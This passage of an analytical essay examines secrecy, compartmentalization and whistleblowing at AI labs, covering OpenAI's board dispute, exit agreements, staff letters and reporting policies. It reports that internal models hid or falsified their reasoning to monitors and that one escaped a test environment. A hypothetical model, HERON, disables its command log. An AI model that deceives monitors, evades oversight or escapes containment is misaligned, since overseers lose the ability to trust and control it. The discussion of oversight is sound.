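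The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and at least one of the Google signers worked in its cloud business. xAI was missing from the list.

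The letter is good evidence that many employees will speak publicly, some of them quite bluntly, about the risks of their own work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more openness about training and internal deployment.

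The letter is weak evidence that knowledge of internal models spreads widely. The signers included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as chief scientists. Anyone could have supported the request after reading the news, particularly a week after the disclosure about Hugging Face. In their comments, Perez, Scholz and Wolfe gave opinions and described the work in general terms, but did not reveal what any unreleased model could do. The letter does not conflict with the reports of tents, because someone shut out of every closed project can still believe that the industry is moving too fast.

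Signing the letter also took less courage than making a complaint, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and both companies endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others online abuse or trouble with a future employer. Another staff letter in 2026 is stronger evidence that employees are willing to disagree with management. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That dispute was also already public, so employees could join it without access to anything secret.

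### What Axios's sources knew

The Axios report of November 2026 comes much closer to describing what the closed projects contain. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

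Details like these must have come from people who ran the tests, read the results or talked to someone who had. Information about dangerous behaviour had therefore spread at least far enough for staff to argue about it and a reporter to hear of it. This is evidence against the most extreme form of compartmentalization, in which only a handful of people know that anything is wrong.

It does not show how many employees knew. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, and even if all two dozen had been employees, they would be less than 0.2% of the combined staff by the LinkedIn count. "Many employees" is the sources' estimate of their colleagues' opinions, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter and to have worried friends. A survey with a known response rate would be better evidence.

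Readers also cannot tell how independent the sources were. Accounts from twenty-four people would be strong evidence if each person had seen a different test, but would add little to a single memo that all of them had heard about. Tents make independence harder to judge, even for the sources. Someone inside one project may know that a model deceived its monitors without knowing that another team has fixed the problem, or that a third team has seen something worse. Mills may have been able to check some of this, since a reporter usually knows who her anonymous sources are, but her readers have to trust her judgment.

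Leak investigations give sources a reason to stay vague. The story describes the models' behaviour in general terms that many people could have supplied. A model's codename and the results of one test would have let outside experts assess the claim, but also let a security team narrow the possible sources to a few people. Employees in the smallest compartments, who may know the most, therefore have the strongest reason to leave out details that would make their warnings convincing.

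Other evidence supports parts of the report. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company's internal models were almost certainly stronger than its public ones. The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test environment at least once. The claim that many staff thought the newest models were unsafe to release depends much more on the anonymous sources.

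Neither company disputed it in the replies that Mills quoted. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

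## Disputes at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Unlike the Axios sources, people in several earlier disputes at OpenAI spoke under their own names, and some later testified under oath. Their accounts make it easier to see who withheld information from whom and whether anyone cited security as the reason.

### What the directors were not told

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose job was to put the public good ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff supported him, and he returned within about five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

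One of them was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who gave her side in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. By her account, directors learned on Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT, and Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he also repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and, after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

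The ChatGPT example became famous, but it is not the strongest, because an executive could honestly have thought the launch too minor to bring to the board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Hardly anyone at the company expected much from it. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

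The claim about safety processes matters more, because a board that does not know when the company uses a safeguard cannot tell whether it works. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one case from the winter of 2022. Altman told directors that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

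The same summary faults Altman for not telling the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, makes the blame less clear. It reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. So someone near the board knew about the test by then, though Altman may not have.

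### What witnesses said in 2026

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in May 2026, the jury watched Toner's recorded testimony. She said she first saw ChatGPT in screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes her testimony as alleging a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

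McCauley testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her account is evidence that Toner was not the only director who objected. But Zilis was not a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit, because she works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him.

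The testimony of two executives who had supported Altman's return is harder to attribute to a grudge. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, but he soon signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the company's deployment safety board. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman's statement was false.

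Altman denied being dishonest. He testified that his dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. He said that he had held the startup fund only temporarily and had never received money from it, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He said he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and that anyone else would have faced a tax problem. This may explain why he held the fund, but it does not explain why directors had to find out about it for themselves.

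The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about what OpenAI owed to its charitable mission and its early donor, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors.

### The outside review

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board's public statement had accurately explained its reasons, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

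Taylor and Summers cited these findings against Toner and McCauley, adding that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. The Decoder treated their article as a refutation of the two women's claims, but the review and Toner's account are largely compatible. In *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, Toner told Greenberg (2025) that the popular story of a board frightened by progress in AI was "just not at all connected to reality". She complained instead that directors could not rely on what they were told, including about safety.

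WilmerHale's summary does not discuss her examples individually, so readers cannot tell which ones the firm believed. Taylor and Summers can speak only about how Altman treated the new board, which he had good reason to keep happy.

### Whether secrecy was the reason

None of these explanations for keeping information from directors involves security. Altman spoke of misunderstandings, and his successors on the board said that ChatGPT had been a minor project. A security reason is also unlikely because, according to Toner's interview with Greenberg, OpenAI showed the directors a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about nine months before its release. The company had therefore already trusted them with one of its most valuable secrets when they learned from Twitter about ChatGPT, which was built on a weaker model.

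The directors' main problem was that they learned nearly everything through the chief executive, whom Toner called the board's "main conduit" to the company. If the safety committee had sent its decisions directly to the board, Toner would not have had to find out later that the committee had approved one enhancement, not three. Anthropic requires internal criticism of a Risk Report to go to its directors, which is one way to add a second source, although management still passes the criticism on.

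Fear also kept information from the board. In October 2023, two executives told directors about their own bad experiences with Altman and sent supporting screenshots. According to Toner, they had not felt comfortable doing so before. She told Greenberg that people who expect a powerful person to stay in power each have a reason to keep quiet, even if many share the same complaint. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could help with that fear, but the board would not have learned about ChatGPT through it, because someone would first have had to regard the launch as wrongdoing.

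The directors also kept their plan to dismiss Altman secret from almost everyone except their lawyers, since they expected him to do all he could to stop them. This secrecy let them reach a decision but left them with few allies when they had to defend it. WilmerHale criticised them for giving key people no notice and Altman no chance to respond. Employees had to take sides within days without knowing what Altman was supposed to have withheld. Murati, despite her complaints about him, testified that the board had not been transparent and that she wanted him back.

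The new directors may have known less than their predecessors about what to ask. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing OpenAI for advanced AI, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, and she left.

### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

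OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and therefore not a threat to national security.

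Within OpenAI, telling employees about the theft at a meeting was close to the opposite of compartmentalization. Any employee there could ask why the forum had been so exposed, and some began to question how seriously the company took security. The executives did not tell outsiders, including the officials best placed to check whether the hacker was acting alone. They argued that the theft was not serious enough to report, not that disclosure would help another attacker. A company has an obvious interest in judging a theft from its own systems to be minor.

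The theft also supports the case for compartments. A shared forum helps researchers from different teams work together, and a safety researcher might come across something there that she had not known to ask about. But it also lets a single intruder read everyone's conversations. The hacker took useful information without obtaining the model weights. OpenAI started tightening access the next year, although its later information tents had several other possible causes.

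### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The publication relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what either had leaked.

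Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises an interview Aschenbrenner gave that June to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

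He says the directors pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy with him for involving the board. Human resources gave him an official warning. He says it also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner months later, over a different document. He had written about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. He says he removed the sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable when it announced that it wanted to solve alignment within four years. An outsider could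 easily have inferred an AGI forecast from that goal, though the two are not quite the same.

Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress, the right level of security for AGI and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He recalls someone at OpenAI telling him that he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo.

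OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but it replied to The New York Times a month later. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security.

The two sides disagree about the order of events. The Times linked Aschenbrenner's memo to the early 2023 intrusion, but Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that intrusion and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. If she is right, he could not have written an internal memo a few weeks before the intrusion. He may have meant a later incident, or someone has the dates wrong.

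### Three readings of the dismissal

Ordinary enforcement of confidentiality could explain much of what happened to Aschenbrenner. Employers commonly forbid staff to send internal plans to outsiders, and a person who writes a document is not the best judge of whether he has removed everything sensitive. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time, and the reporting does not connect him with any complaint to the board. On this reading, Aschenbrenner broke a rule and later described his punishment in the way that best suited him.

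The questions about loyalty do not fit this reading well, because an investigator can determine whether a document contained secrets without asking what its author did during a boardroom crisis. An insider-threat investigator might ask, since the SL5 draft lists disgruntlement as a warning sign, but that shows how easily a leak investigation can become an investigation into dissent. If Aschenbrenner, the only public source for the questions, remembers them accurately, they are the best evidence for retaliation.

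His own account supports a mixture of the two explanations. He does not claim that OpenAI invented the shared document, but he says that sharing it would normally have led to a warning and that he was dismissed instead because of the memo. The memo told directors that the company's secrets were poorly protected. A company could describe it as normal discipline to treat the memo as a first offence and penalise a second more heavily. But if OpenAI's earlier warning to him over the memo was improper, the dismissal was partly retaliation, even if every manager involved sincerely believed that he had leaked.

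This mixed reading seems the most likely, if Aschenbrenner quoted the company correctly. Bourgeois's statement contradicts it, though the part the Times quoted did not address the warning or the questions about loyalty. The written warning would show what OpenAI objected to. It would also help to know what prompted the search of Aschenbrenner's messages, and what happened to other employees who had sent similar documents to outsiders.

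OpenAI cited security as its reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner, but security would be a poor reason for the earlier warning. A memo about weak defences is sensitive because a thief could use it, but directors should see it if management is not acting on it, and OpenAI had already told them about the 2023 intrusion. The whistleblower protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend would have covered the memo, even if OpenAI could still have disciplined Aschenbrenner for the document.

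Aschenbrenner worked on safety and wanted more security, which differs from the usual picture of security staff wanting to restrict information and safety staff wanting to share it. Following his advice could well have meant more compartments and fewer people with access to training methods. He objected to how management handled criticism of its security, not to secrecy as such.

Izmailov's case supports few conclusions. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. There is no public evidence that the alleged leak concerned o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then developing in a closed project.

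### Exit agreements

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. OpenAI threatened to take away other departing employees' vested equity, which they had already earned, if they did not sign.

Kokotajlo, who later wrote the case against secret AGI projects, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He says the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause forbidding him to criticise it, and that he would have lost his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided to give up the equity so that he could speak freely. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, signed and said he did so only to keep his equity. He also had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed.

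Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, and Altman then confirmed that they were real. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his statement. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but that the threat to do so should not have been in any of its documents. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. He promised that former employees would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed.

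Security cannot justify a non-disparagement clause, because a nondisclosure agreement already forbids former employees to reveal secrets. The clause adds only a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. It would stop a safety researcher from calling a company's published safety plan inadequate, even if she relied only on the published text. Hiding the agreement made it more effective, because outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could have taken this as a sign that they were satisfied, when some of them had agreed not to criticise it.

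The threat could keep people quiet without being carried out, which weakens the defence that OpenAI never carried it out. Hilton kept silent for about a year because of it. It is unknown how many others did the same, and some people who signed surely had nothing critical to say.

Altman's claim that he did not know raises the question of what information reached the chief executive. Either a policy that threatened his staff's largest asset remained in force without his knowledge, or he misled the public about it. Kokotajlo pointed out that company leaders had signed off on the policy.

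### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a follow-up letter on 1 July, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported their allegation that OpenAI had made staff sign away federal whistleblower rights.

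This accusation is more serious than the one about non-disparagement, because a former employee who cannot criticise a company in public might still warn a regulator in private. If she believes her contract forbids this, or that she would lose any reward for it, she has much less reason to try.

The letter became public through Senator Grassley, who had also spent years trying to get the CIA monitoring letters released. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of any new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. Requiring employees to ask permission alerts the company to a complaint before the regulator receives it.

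His letter also cited a Washington Post report about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Employees had told the newspaper that the company rushed the model's safety tests to meet a launch date it had set for itself. Staff might take this sort of concern to a regulator, and they could do so without revealing secrets about how the model works. They would need to disclose only the planned and actual length of the tests.

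The public record on the complaint remains one-sided, and the whistleblowers are anonymous. Their lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The agreements should be judged by their wording. Some confidentiality terms protect real secrets, and one sentence saying that nothing in the contract prevents a report to the authorities would protect whistleblowers without exposing those secrets.

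### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two former employees signed anonymously. The only current employee of any company to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about but thought the right to warn was important. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

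It asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property had appropriate protection.
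4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risk public after other processes had failed.

The first principle addresses OpenAI's exit agreements, and a company can follow it without revealing any secrets. The second would have given the two executives who confided in OpenAI's directors a safer way to do so, and Aschenbrenner an approved way to reach the board.

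The last two are harder to reconcile. The third allows a company to protect its trade secrets, while the fourth would excuse an employee who publishes confidential material after the proper channels have failed. The signers tried to limit this conflict by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But they also said that employees should remain free to go to the public as long as no such process exists, and they did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In the HERON case, the engineer might think that three weeks without an answer meant the process had failed, while the safety committee might think its investigation was still under way.

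Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the fourth principle was reckless. He supported some protection for whistleblowers but argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He said that people who cared about AGI risk had always been able to discuss it publicly as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If they broke that confidentiality, he argued, product teams would stop trusting them and stop inviting them to meetings.

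Achiam's last point deserves the most weight because it describes how a right to disclose could lead to more compartments. A manager who fears that a safety researcher may publish what she learns can leave her off the access list. She would then know less about any risks, even though she had a stronger right to warn about them. A company could reduce this problem by letting her take confidential evidence to a regulator or an approved expert, and allowing public disclosure only if they too fail to act. The signers asked for something close to this, but companies would have to build the channels first.

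He probably overstated how freely current and former employees could already speak. Until the exit agreements came to light a few weeks earlier, Hilton and other former employees had not been free to criticise OpenAI, even if they revealed no secrets. The four current OpenAI employees did not behave like people who felt free to speak either, although signing a letter about retaliation may attract more attention from an employer than voicing ordinary worries about AGI.

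### What the disputes have in common

No one in these disputes complained of being kept out of a compartment. Directors lacked information because the chief executive did not pass it on or because staff were afraid to, and former employees kept quiet because of a contract. Aschenbrenner had the information he needed for his memo and got into trouble over where he sent it. OpenAI cited the need to protect confidential information only for the two dismissals. Most of these problems could have occurred even at a company that shared every test result with its whole staff.

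The outcomes depended heavily on money and publicity. OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity within weeks of the Vox report, after using it for at least a year. Directors who tried to act on their concerns without explaining them lost their seats. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could speak early because both were willing to give up a large sum. A reporting system should not depend on people being willing to do that.

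These few cases all come from one company and are not independent of one another. Sutskever helped remove Altman, and The Information described Aschenbrenner as Sutskever's ally. Kokotajlo and Hilton appear in both the dispute over exit agreements and the open letter. Much of the evidence comes from one conflict over Altman's leadership, which would probably have divided the company whatever its access rules had been.

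These disputes are also known only because somebody was willing and able to describe them. The public record leaves out employees who raised a concern and got a sensible answer, as well as those who kept to agreements restricting what they could say. The disputes therefore cannot show how often OpenAI punished dissent, or whether it did so more than its competitors. A company with stricter compartments might have fewer public disputes because fewer of its employees know enough to start one.

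## What staff may report, to whom, and under what protection

An employee who wants to report a danger may be unable to describe it without revealing a secret. If an unreleased model has misbehaved, even the model's existence may be confidential. Intelligence agencies deal with this by naming officials who may hear complaints that contain secrets. AI developers and legislators have begun to do something similar, mostly since the disputes at OpenAI, but their rules differ on who may report, what they must believe, and who may receive the report.

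Suppose an engineer maintains the servers that store HERON's command log. She does not work on safety and is not on the HERON list. While tracing a fault, she finds one page of a test report, which records that the model switched off the log in 9 of 300 runs. The other pages are inside the compartment, so she can't tell whether they explain that someone had told the model to do it or describe what it did next.

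### OpenAI's policy

In October 2024, a few months after the complaint to the SEC became public, OpenAI became the first leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In that version, OpenAI (2024) told staff to report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Reports of some kinds of misconduct went directly to the board's audit committee. Objections to "business or policy choices", including product launches, went to the teams in charge of those choices. The company also asked staff not to investigate on their own.

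The current policy, which OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, drops that request and makes AI safety concerns a separate category. Examples include a breach of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing and new risks from a model's capabilities. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these in the normal course of work. If that doesn't work, an employee can go to the compliance team, either openly or through the Integrity Line, which lets the team exchange messages with her without learning who she is.

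The compliance team then takes expert advice and decides what to do. It may conclude that the right people are already handling the matter, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, so an employee can't count on reaching the board. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, OpenAI answered that staff could report to a director or a board committee, but the policy describes no direct route to either.

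OpenAI says the review aims to find out whether the right people are making a safety decision "based on sufficient information". That is a good question to ask in a company with closed projects. Several members of the HERON safety committee voted after reading a memo that left out the 9 runs in 300. A compliance officer could establish this without judging whether the model was dangerous, but she would have to read the original memo, and the policy gives her no stated right to enter a compartment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports may consult its AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, which helps only if those experts have access to the compartment.

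OpenAI's policy does not mention tents, but it lists bypassing access controls, leaking to the media and giving confidential information to outsiders as misconduct. The engineer may report the page she has, but OpenAI could discipline her for using a colleague's login to read the rest. This is a sensible rule against theft, but it means someone else has to look at the missing pages. She may not learn what they contain, because the company promises to explain outcomes only as far as it considers appropriate. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

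A manager could also punish an employee for a complaint by removing her from a closed project and saying that her work no longer requires access. OpenAI's definition of retaliation could cover this, since it includes cutting someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating her. But when the Future of Life Institute asked which forms of retaliation the policy prohibited, with "exclusion from meetings or information" as one option, OpenAI named dismissal, demotion, reduced pay and harassment. Under a need-to-know rule, an employee would find it hard to prove that she lost access because of her complaint.

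OpenAI now tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, which removes the main problem that the SEC complaint alleged. It still forbids them to reveal trade secrets in any other way, citing the technology's importance to national security as a reason.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. Anthropic also has a broader policy on breaches of the law and of company rules, but keeps it internal.

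Anthropic staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. That officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and helps approve the Risk Reports, so a complaint that a Risk Report left something out would go to one of the people who had approved it. Complaints about the officer go to the company's president, who sits on the board but is also one of its most senior managers. The Future of Life Institute scored the policy zero on whether it provides a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

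In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version with more ways to report, including one for asking informally whether something might breach the RSP. The informal route suits the engineer, who has a question but not yet an accusation. A model does not breach the RSP by switching off a log, but the company might if it left the finding out of a Risk Report that should have contained it. To make that complaint, she would need to know whether any Risk Report covers HERON and what the full text contains, and she may not be among the 200 or more employees who receive it.

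Neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute describes any rule about compartmented information in Anthropic's policy. Such a rule could be short, but it would need to name someone who may read everything relevant to a complaint and state that sharing compartmented information with that person does not breach a compartment's nondisclosure agreement.

Neither company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well it follows its policy, and AIWI notes that Anthropic once gave METR some informal information about use of the reporting system. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

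### Developers without a public policy

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of nine developers with a public whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The institute found nothing at all from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The other five had published fragments:

- Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own.
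- Meta summarises its policy in its code of conduct and lets only staff read the full text. It was also writing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk, which would end up with an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk.
- xAI has stated that employees may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.
- Alibaba and Mistral state that they have whistleblowing rules or a policy.

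Meta's procedure would allow anonymous reports, but every final recipient it names is part of management. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes another reason for staff there to be cautious. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it.

The institute also scored each developer's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while the other five averaged 1 or less. These scores are rough. Google's relies heavily on its own survey answers, which outsiders cannot compare with a published policy, and OpenAI received zero for two-way anonymous messaging although its policy provides for it. All nine companies received zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

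A company gives up very little by publishing its whistleblowing policy, because the policy contains procedures and no technical secrets. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes, among its examples of a healthy risk culture, telling workers about the policy every year and making it easy to find. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories of the code's safety chapter, so two of them had not published their policies by June. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

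### What staff know about their policies

*AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors AIWI interviewed from leading developers did not know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent felt poorly informed about the procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken whistleblowing training.

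This is useful evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of its size. AIWI doesn't give the number of participants, the questions they were asked or a percentage for the "large share". People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried about their employers than their colleagues are. AIWI also counts employees who have never heard of a policy together with those who have read it and found it confusing, though the two groups need different help. Its account dates from before Anthropic published anything. A company could find out how common the problem is among its own staff with a short anonymous survey.

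AIWI also warns that internal reporting is risky. It cites figures from the SEC's programme, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Employers also can't punish whistleblowers they don't know about, and they may never learn of a confidential report to the SEC. The figures therefore support anonymous internal channels as well as going straight to a regulator.

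OpenAI has no access to the technical data that would identify a user of the Integrity Line. In a small compartment, though, the details of a report can still point to its author, as they can with a leak to the press. The engineer would be slightly harder to identify, because nobody would expect her to have seen the test results.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers also cannot lawfully use a contract or policy, including a compartment's nondisclosure agreement, to prevent these reports.

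The engineer's first difficulty is that her job may not make her a covered employee. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests HERON clearly qualifies. The engineer could argue that she does too, because critical safety incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and she maintains the log that the monitoring relies on. The company would reply that her job is to maintain servers. A court could reasonably agree with either. Compartmentalization helps the company's argument because it divides work into narrow tasks, so fewer employees can show that judging risk was part of their job.

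The second difficulty is the size of the danger. The California Legislature's *Whistleblower Protections* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as evade its developer's control. The page is decent evidence of evasion, but it contains nothing about deaths or damage.

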